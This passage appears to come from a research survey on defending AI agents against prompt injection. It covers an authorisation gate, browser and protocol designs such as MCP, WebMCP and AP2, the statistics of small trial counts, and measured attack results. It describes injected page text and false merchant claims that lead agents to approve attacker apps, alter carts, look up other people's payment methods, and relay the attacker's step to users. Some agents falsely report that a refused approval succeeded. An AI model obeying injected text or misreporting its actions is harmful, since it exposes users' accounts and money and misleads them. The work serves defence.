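None of the 70 attack runs succeeded, but this nearly follows from the design. Every attack task had an empty envelope, and the test site offered no other route to the action. The runs do provide evidence that the agents would have caused harm each time without the gate. The 73 authorised runs are just as important, because a gate that rejected everything would also have stopped every attack.

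Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates an agent's mistake from its effect more directly. The study recorded a single request from a model after it had read injected text, then submitted that same request under different permissions. Of the 2,054 actions that five small models chose outside their tasks, 1,649 went through with broad permissions and none went through with permissions limited to the task. The other 405 had failed even with broad permissions, so comparing only the totals might wrongly credit the limits with stopping all 2,054.

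Hossen's 73 of 73 is not a typical success rate for prompt injection. The note was direct and easy to see, and the attack needed only a link and a button, or one short form. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) observes that agents in WASP sometimes "resist" an injection only because carrying it out is too much work. The test site also had no login and didn't make users confirm their identity again before an approval, whereas some real services require this for sensitive access.

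Rewording the consent screen made no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved in all ten attack runs that used a version with instructions to review the app, the account and the access code first. In all 53 unwanted approvals, the code on the screen contained the word "privileged".

### When the task and the page name different accounts

In the near-miss test, the user authorises the right app but for a different account. The task covers Billing Workspace Archive, while the page and the consent screen request access to Billing Workspace. The page contains no attack text. An envelope that listed only the app would not prevent this mistake.

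Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 did not submit it in any of its eight runs. It reported that the accounts didn't match and that it had not approved the request.

A gap this wide would almost never arise by chance if the two models had the same error rate, so they probably do differ on this page. But eight runs are too few to show that GPT-5.5 is reliable, since its true error rate on this page could be as high as about 37%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.5 had also approved the attacker's request in every undefended run of the main test. It detected the problem when the page contradicted an account in its task, but not when the task mentioned no account. A check for contradictions therefore gives little protection to a user who asks only for a summary.

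### A written policy and the effect of page labels

Hossen also tried putting the rule in the prompt, telling the agent to treat the user's task as the only authority for any approval and page text as untrusted. If a page requested an unrelated approval, the agent was to refuse it and finish the summary. The gate enforces nearly the same policy.

With this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the attacker's access in 7 of 10 runs. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had asked for.

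The same instruction looked much more effective on another version of the site, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded, but that version contained labels that no attacker would supply. The page's code marked the note as untrusted, the web addresses identified each party, and the consent screen used the term "OAuth", which also appeared in the instruction.

| Defence, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attacks completed, pages without labels | Attacks completed, pages with labels |
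|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Written policy in the prompt | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gate at the website | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The labels alone gave no protection, since every attack succeeded on the labelled pages when the prompt contained no policy. The model probably used the labels to work out where the policy applied. Without them, it had to recognise that an "access review" was the kind of approval the policy prohibited. But the two versions differed in several ways, so the test can't show which labels mattered.

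Despite the small numbers, the difference between 7 and 1 is probably real. If the page version made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence that the policy helped on the unlabelled pages is much weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 10 of 10 and 7 of 10 about 20% of the time.

A developer who tested only the labelled pages would have reported a 10% attack success rate for a defence that failed 70% of the time on more realistic pages. Such labels can easily get into a test by accident, because researchers need to track which page belongs to the attacker. Hossen recommends removing the labels, counting the requests an agent sends as well as the actions that succeed, and including both authorised tasks and near misses.

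Other researchers have found similar problems with overly convenient tests. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that defences which performed well on short texts failed on long ones, where in most cases the same attack succeeded every time. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to malware that behaves well when it detects a test environment, and advises testing an agent in several set-ups and reporting the worst result. By that standard, the figure for the written policy is 7 of 10.

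### What none out of ten can show

Most of Hossen's test conditions had five to ten runs. On the labelled pages, for example, a less direct note in small print failed against GPT-5.4 in all 10 runs, but that is too few to show that it would always fail.

Suppose the note's true success rate is *p*. The chance that it fails in ten independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is the value of *p* that would produce ten failures only 2.5% of the time:

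(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

Using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a result of 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and 10 of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. For a result of zero, the upper limit falls slowly as the number of runs grows.

| Runs, all without a success | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
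| 30 | 12% |
| 70 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, which gives 26% for 10 runs and 3% for 100.

Many AI studies calculate error bars by estimating the standard error as √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*), where *r* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. This formula doesn't work here, because when *r* is 0, the estimated error is also 0 and the result looks perfectly certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the method understates uncertainty in small tests in general. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations.

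Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals safe but wider than necessary, and prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For a result of 0 out of 10, their upper limits are about 28% and 29%, respectively. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval performed well in small tests. The choice of interval matters much less here than the number of runs.

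All these limits apply only to repeats of the test with the same page and note. An attacker could rewrite the note, and a more direct version in the main text succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 4 of 10 runs.

The calculation is less useful for the gate. A model might well obey the eleventh note after ignoring ten, but the gate's comparison would reject the same request every time. The gate can fail if the envelope is wrong or an action bypasses the check, and repeating the same test would not reveal either problem.

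### Turning a task into an envelope

Hossen wrote some of the envelopes by hand. A short program extracted the rest by searching each task for two fixed sentence patterns, one for each kind of authorised task. It gave tasks that matched neither pattern an empty envelope. This was enough to test whether the gate enforces an envelope correctly, but real users phrase their requests in many ways. A program that handled free text would make mistakes, and each one would lead the service to reject an action the user wanted or permit one they didn't.

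Vague requests are difficult for any program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "triage these tickets", a request that states a goal but doesn't limit which records the agent may change or whom it may contact. Hossen's gate would require the user to restate such a task with the exact details. Someone setting up a billing connection would need to copy the webhook address into the request, which removes part of the reason for using an agent. A careless user might also copy the attacker's address from the guide.

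In the tests, every guide that listed an address listed the attacker's. The study therefore doesn't show how often the gate would block legitimate setup work, or how often users would have to rephrase their tasks.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a model interpret the user's task but keep web content away from the model. In their system, PAuth, each service receives the task and uses a language model to translate it into a short program. Fixed code then works out from the program which request the service should expect.

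Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs that figure, so the agent can't alter it. Chase divides the figure by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or a different recipient, Chase asks the user. An envelope of fixed values couldn't handle this task, because the user didn't know the amount when giving the instruction.

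PAuth accepted all 100 harmless tasks in its benchmark and stopped all 634 altered requests. However, Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and treat vague wording as a separate problem. They also tested calls to software tools, not clicks on web pages. If a value comes from a document, such as the third email address in a contacts file, the agent can propose a new version of the task with that address highlighted, which the user then has to check.

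This approach reduces privacy because a service needs to see the user's task to check a request against it. PAuth sends the full text of the task to every connected service. If a user mentioned a medical appointment and a bank transfer in the same task, every service would see both.

Another option is to have users write their limits in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants set four rules before an agent began a simulated day of work, while others approved or refused its actions as they arose. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions as they arose, and 19 points less than an automatic reviewer. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result gives little reason to expect that users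 will write good limits themselves.

Few studies have examined envelopes that set the wrong limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that every enforcement paper it surveyed assumed the policy was correct. It argues that mistakes in policies are probably at least as large a risk as failures to enforce them. Tasks also change as work proceeds, and an envelope fixed at the start can't adjust to those changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that delegation needs rules for updating an agent's permissions as well as a way to verify them.

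### Making the same comparison in the browser

A site may never adopt such a gate. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar comparison in a browser extension, which examines each request as the browser sends it to the website. Unlike a click, the request often identifies the operation, such as placing an order or adding a login key.

The extension still depends on the site's developers, or someone they trust, to list what the site's requests mean and write a set of possible permissions. Meng and colleagues made such a list by hand for 51 operations on GitLab. A language model then selects the permissions the user's task requires, without access to any web page, and the user confirms them. The models they tested chose correctly more than 94% of the time. If a task is too vague, ceLLMate grants no permissions. Under its rules, a request to buy a coffee maker is too vague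 unless the user names a shop.

Hossen notes that a browser could check a webhook this way, because the outgoing request contains the full address. An access grant is harder to check because the request may refer to a pending approval whose client and account only the service knows. In that case, the service has to make the comparison or share its record.

ceLLMate also shows why some permissions need a limit on repetition. A rule that permits orders under $50 would let an agent place two orders of $49 each. Registering the same webhook twice does little harm, but a gate for payments would have to count them.

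### Recognising an agent's request

The gate should apply only when an agent is acting. A person who approves an app by hand on the consent screen has no envelope, and the service shouldn't refuse them for that reason. But an agent in a signed-in browser uses the person's own session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, says that outside services often can't tell that an agent is impersonating its user. It recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

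The service also needs to receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't tamper with. Hossen's test server had this information from the start. A company that runs agents on its own internal sites could arrange the same, since it controls both the agents and the sites. On the open web, browsers and websites would need a shared standard, perhaps one based on signed records of what the user wants.

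A service could instead send the approval request to the user directly. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing method in which the user's login service sends a prompt to a device the user has registered, such as a phone. An agent that controls only the browser can't approve the request. The user still has to read the prompt carefully, as with a confirmation in the browser.

Each gate protects only the actions that pass through it. An attacker who can't get an agent to approve an app may try another way to reach the same data. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* lists several attacker goals in WASP that grant access to a GitLab project, including adding a member, creating an access token and transferring the project to a new owner. A site that checked only its consent screen would leave all of these actions unchecked.

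### When the agent passes the request on to the user

An attack may continue after the gate rejects its request. In 49 of the 53 access-grant attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for the user, often in the attacker's own words. The agent did not warn in any of these answers that the step was unrelated to the task.

A user who follows that advice opens the real consent screen and approves the attacker's app. The gate allows it because the click really is the user's. This is ordinary consent phishing, except that the bait comes from an assistant the user trusts.

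In two other runs, the agent reported that it had approved the access when the service had refused it. The rejection page may have contributed, because its message was only that the review could not be completed. In the webhook tests, the page's message was that the address could not be added, and the agent reported the failure correctly in every final answer. Hossen recommends that the user receive the service's decision directly, and that designers treat the agent's summary as text that may still contain the attacker's message.

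## Tool annotations and payment mandates: declaring purpose instead of inferring it

Hossen's gate needs a list of what the user has authorised, and a browser that checks clicks needs a description of what each click will do. Software usually infers both. Three public specifications provide ways to declare this information instead. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's developer describes what the tool does. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets website developers describe their sites' actions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user approve a signed statement of what the agent may buy.

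### Annotations in MCP

An MCP server offers tools, which are functions that a model can call through a client program. Four optional annotations indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. A client might run a read-only tool at once but ask the user before running a destructive one.

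The server's developer writes these annotations, and a malicious developer could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, therefore describes all of them as hints. It warns that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

Even an honest annotation can fail to flag a harmful action. The Model Context Protocol defines a non-destructive update as one that only adds something. Read literally, this definition could cover placing an order, since that adds an order to the account. It could also cover approving an app or registering a webhook, the two actions in Hossen's tests.

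If a tool has no annotations, the client is supposed to assume the worst. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers supply none and that clients vary in how strictly they apply this default. A strict client would ask the user to approve many harmless tools, which adds to approval fatigue. The project's interest group on annotations counts six proposals for changing them. Ideas under discussion include marking tools that can send data out of the system and tools whose effects the user can undo.

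### Questions from a tool to the user

An MCP server can also ask the user for missing information, which the protocol calls elicitation. If a tool needs an order number, its server could ask the user for it, so the agent would not have to search through private records, a behavior Cheong and colleagues observed.

In MCP's current version, dated 28 July 2026, a server requests information from the user while it is handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes two modes for this. In form mode, the client collects structured answers, such as a date or a choice from a list. In URL mode, it sends the user to a web page, so that sensitive information doesn't pass through the client. The client then repeats its original request to learn the outcome.

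The client displays a question that the server wrote, so a dishonest server could present a risky step as routine. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard based on MCP's text, requires clients to identify who is asking and let the user decline or cancel. Before opening a web page, the client must also show the page's host and get the user's consent. The user can then see where a question comes from, but still has to judge whether it is misleading.

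### WebMCP: actions that a website declares

To search for flights, a web agent normally has to find the right fields, type into them and click "Search". With WebMCP, a travel site can instead offer a searchFlights tool, as in an example from TheStackFox (2026). The agent calls it with an origin, a destination and a date, and receives structured results. According to specification.website's *WebMCP*, each tool has a name, a description, a definition of its inputs and optional annotations.

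This would make an agent's actions easier to check, because a call to a shop's basket tool, unlike a click, could include the product and quantity. Ordinary code could then compare the call with a limit such as "one blue kettle" without interpreting the page to work out what a button does.

The site's developer writes both the tool's description and the JavaScript that runs when the agent calls it, and the two may not match. A tool named "add to basket" could place an order. Software can read the recipient and amount in many web forms, as the Verifiable Action Card does, but it generally can't tell what a JavaScript function will do from its name and inputs. Even an accurate description doesn't show whether the user wanted to add a kettle to the basket or order it.

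Declared tools can also carry prompt injections, either in their names and descriptions or in what they return, such as product reviews. Third-party scripts could presumably register tools too, since browsers generally give such scripts the same powers as the site's own code.

In the Chromium team's *Intent to Experiment*, agents act through an interface that the web application controls and the user can also see. This helps the user follow the agent's work, but showing confirmations in the browser's own window, as with the Verifiable Action Card, would still be safer.

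WebMCP is still experimental. Engineers from Microsoft and Google edit the draft, and the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* says the draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* reported that Google announced a public trial in Chrome 149 in May 2026, which lets developers test the feature on live sites. In June, no major browser supported it by default, and Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* recorded opposition from at least one browser maker. In October, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described the design as subject to change.

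### Following a purchase through AP2

Google's AP2, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do. The original version had an Intent Mandate for the user's request and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase, as Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* explains. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money.

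Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes and stays to approve the purchase. The agent assembles a cart, and the shop signs it. The agent then drafts both mandates and passes them to AP2's Trusted Surface, such as a wallet app or part of the browser. This component must not use a language model. It displays the mandates, has the user confirm with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs them.

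AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the remaining checks among three parties. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the cart it signed. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token is valid for that cart. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed cart. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the cart changes, so an attacker can't attach the approval to different goods. All these checks must run in ordinary code.

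If the user wants to leave before the agent finds the shoes, they approve "open" mandates that contain limits instead of a finished cart. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

| | User approves on the spot | User delegates in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A finished cart and payment | Limits on goods, shops and price |
| When the user approves it | After the shop signs the cart | Before the agent completes the cart |
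| Who approves the finished cart | The user | The agent |
| What the shop verifies | The cart is the one the user approved | The cart is the one the agent approved, and it meets the user's limits |
| What the credential provider verifies | The user approved this payment | The payment meets the user's limits |

The delegated purchase resembles Hossen's authority envelope because the shop and the credential provider check the request against limits set earlier. AP2 also handles prices that the user doesn't yet know.

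### A $200 price cap

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a delegated purchase of a limited-edition shoe. The open Checkout Mandate permits one pair of a specified model and size from one shop. The open Payment Mandate names the same shop as payee and caps the price at $200. Both expire after an hour.

The shop offers the shoes for $199. Since AP2 records amounts in cents, the credential provider checks that the payee is on the list and that

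0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000

The payment passes. At $201, the amount would be 20,100 cents and the provider would refuse it. A shop or provider can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

The cap limits the loss if someone misleads the agent, but doesn't ensure a good price. If the shop normally charged $150 and raised the price to $199 for agents, the mandate would still allow the payment. Limits on goods and shops matter too, because a mandate that allowed any purchase up to $200 would let an attacker sell the agent something worthless.

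The $200 cap also applies to each payment, so limiting total spending requires a separate budget. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected or the user has allowed repeat purchases. But it lets payment companies choose whether to refuse overlapping mandates. Because an agent may disobey, the documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

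Much still depends on how the agent turns the user's request into limits. AP2 lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles, but the agent drafts the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the specification leaves that step to developers. The agent may also have read untrusted text by then, because mandates identify permitted goods by an ID, often the shop's stock code, which the agent will usually have to look up in a catalogue before the user signs. PAuth and ceLLMate instead keep web content away from the model that interprets the task.

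### Security tests of payment agents

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested an agent built on the earlier version of AP2. The user asked for basketball shoes, and one product's description contained instructions to favour that product. The agent ranked it first in all ten trials. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain someone else's account data and succeeded twice. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate. The user also still had to approve the cart, so a high ranking did not guarantee a purchase.

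Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on Google's sample code for version 0.2, with an honest user and a malicious merchant. The merchant's text led the agent to look up another person's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials, and to alter the cart, for example by adding an item, in 56% of 50 trials. These figures come from the most successful of three sets of attack wordings. The two earlier sets succeeded in 32% and 60% of trials for the lookup, and in 14% and 34% for the cart.

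A third attack used false claims instead of instructions. For example, the merchant said that a cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The rate was 23.3% with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more resistant, but the Claude result shows that a model can learn to question such claims.

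Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the assistant was better protected against false claims in the user's messages than in web content.

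Louck and colleagues tested what AP2's limits could prevent by applying two of them to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. All these attacks used false statements instead of instructions.

| Effect of the attack | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker | 634 | A list of permitted payees blocked all |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A cap at the displayed price blocked all |
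| Agent chooses a more expensive product | 567 | A tight cap blocked all, but a generous budget would not |
| Agent adds an item without changing the total | 597 | A price cap blocked none |

AP2 also lets a mandate list the permitted goods and quantities. That limit should reject an extra item, but the test didn't apply it. All these limits are optional, and Google's sample agent for purchases approved on the spot leaves them empty. In that case, the user has to catch the problem when reviewing the cart.

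A mandate can't stop an agent from looking up another person's payment methods, because the lookup happens before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues propose taking the account identifier out of the agent's control and letting the login session determine whose payment methods the agent can use.

To guard against misleading product claims, they suggest that the agent ask the user whenever it chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest match and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 successful attacks in one test, which was inevitable because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of more expensive products where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one. An attacker who matched the cheapest price would avoid the rule.

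### The designers' position

AP2's documentation says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It also says that signed limits cap the loss malicious product text can cause. The results above support this only where a developer has filled in the limits and set them tightly.

Google accepted the report on the payment-method lookup as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. When Louck and colleagues published their paper, the fix was in progress and the flaw could still be exploited in the current sample code. They had reported the false product claims separately, and those findings were still under review.

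### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved particular content and that nobody has changed it since. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to hold the signing key instead of the user, in which case the shop relies on the provider's assurance that the user consented.

The signature can be valid even if the user's decision was based on a lie. Suppose a shop falsely tells the agent that the blue kettle has been discontinued, and the agent selects a more expensive one. The Trusted Surface correctly displays the more expensive kettle and its price, and the user approves. The mandates accurately record the purchase, but they don't have to include the false claim that led to it. They could help the shop show that the user agreed to buy the kettle, but give the user little evidence of having been misled.

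A user can also sign limits that are broader than the request. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogue 48 threats to AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and rate eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. This shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

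In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. An update has weakened the part of the agent that compares proposed limits with the request. The merchant claims that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 cap and no restriction on the payee. The Trusted Surface displays both terms, and the user accepts the merchant's explanation and approves the mandate. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, and every signature and limit is valid.

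Aviv and colleagues warn that an MCP tool's question could also mislead the user by imitating an AP2 approval without producing the Trusted Surface's record. For the camera, they recommend that the Trusted Surface show the exact maximum and reject any cap above the user's limit. To reject such a cap, the Trusted Surface would need to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because in AP2 the agent drafts the content that the Trusted Surface displays.
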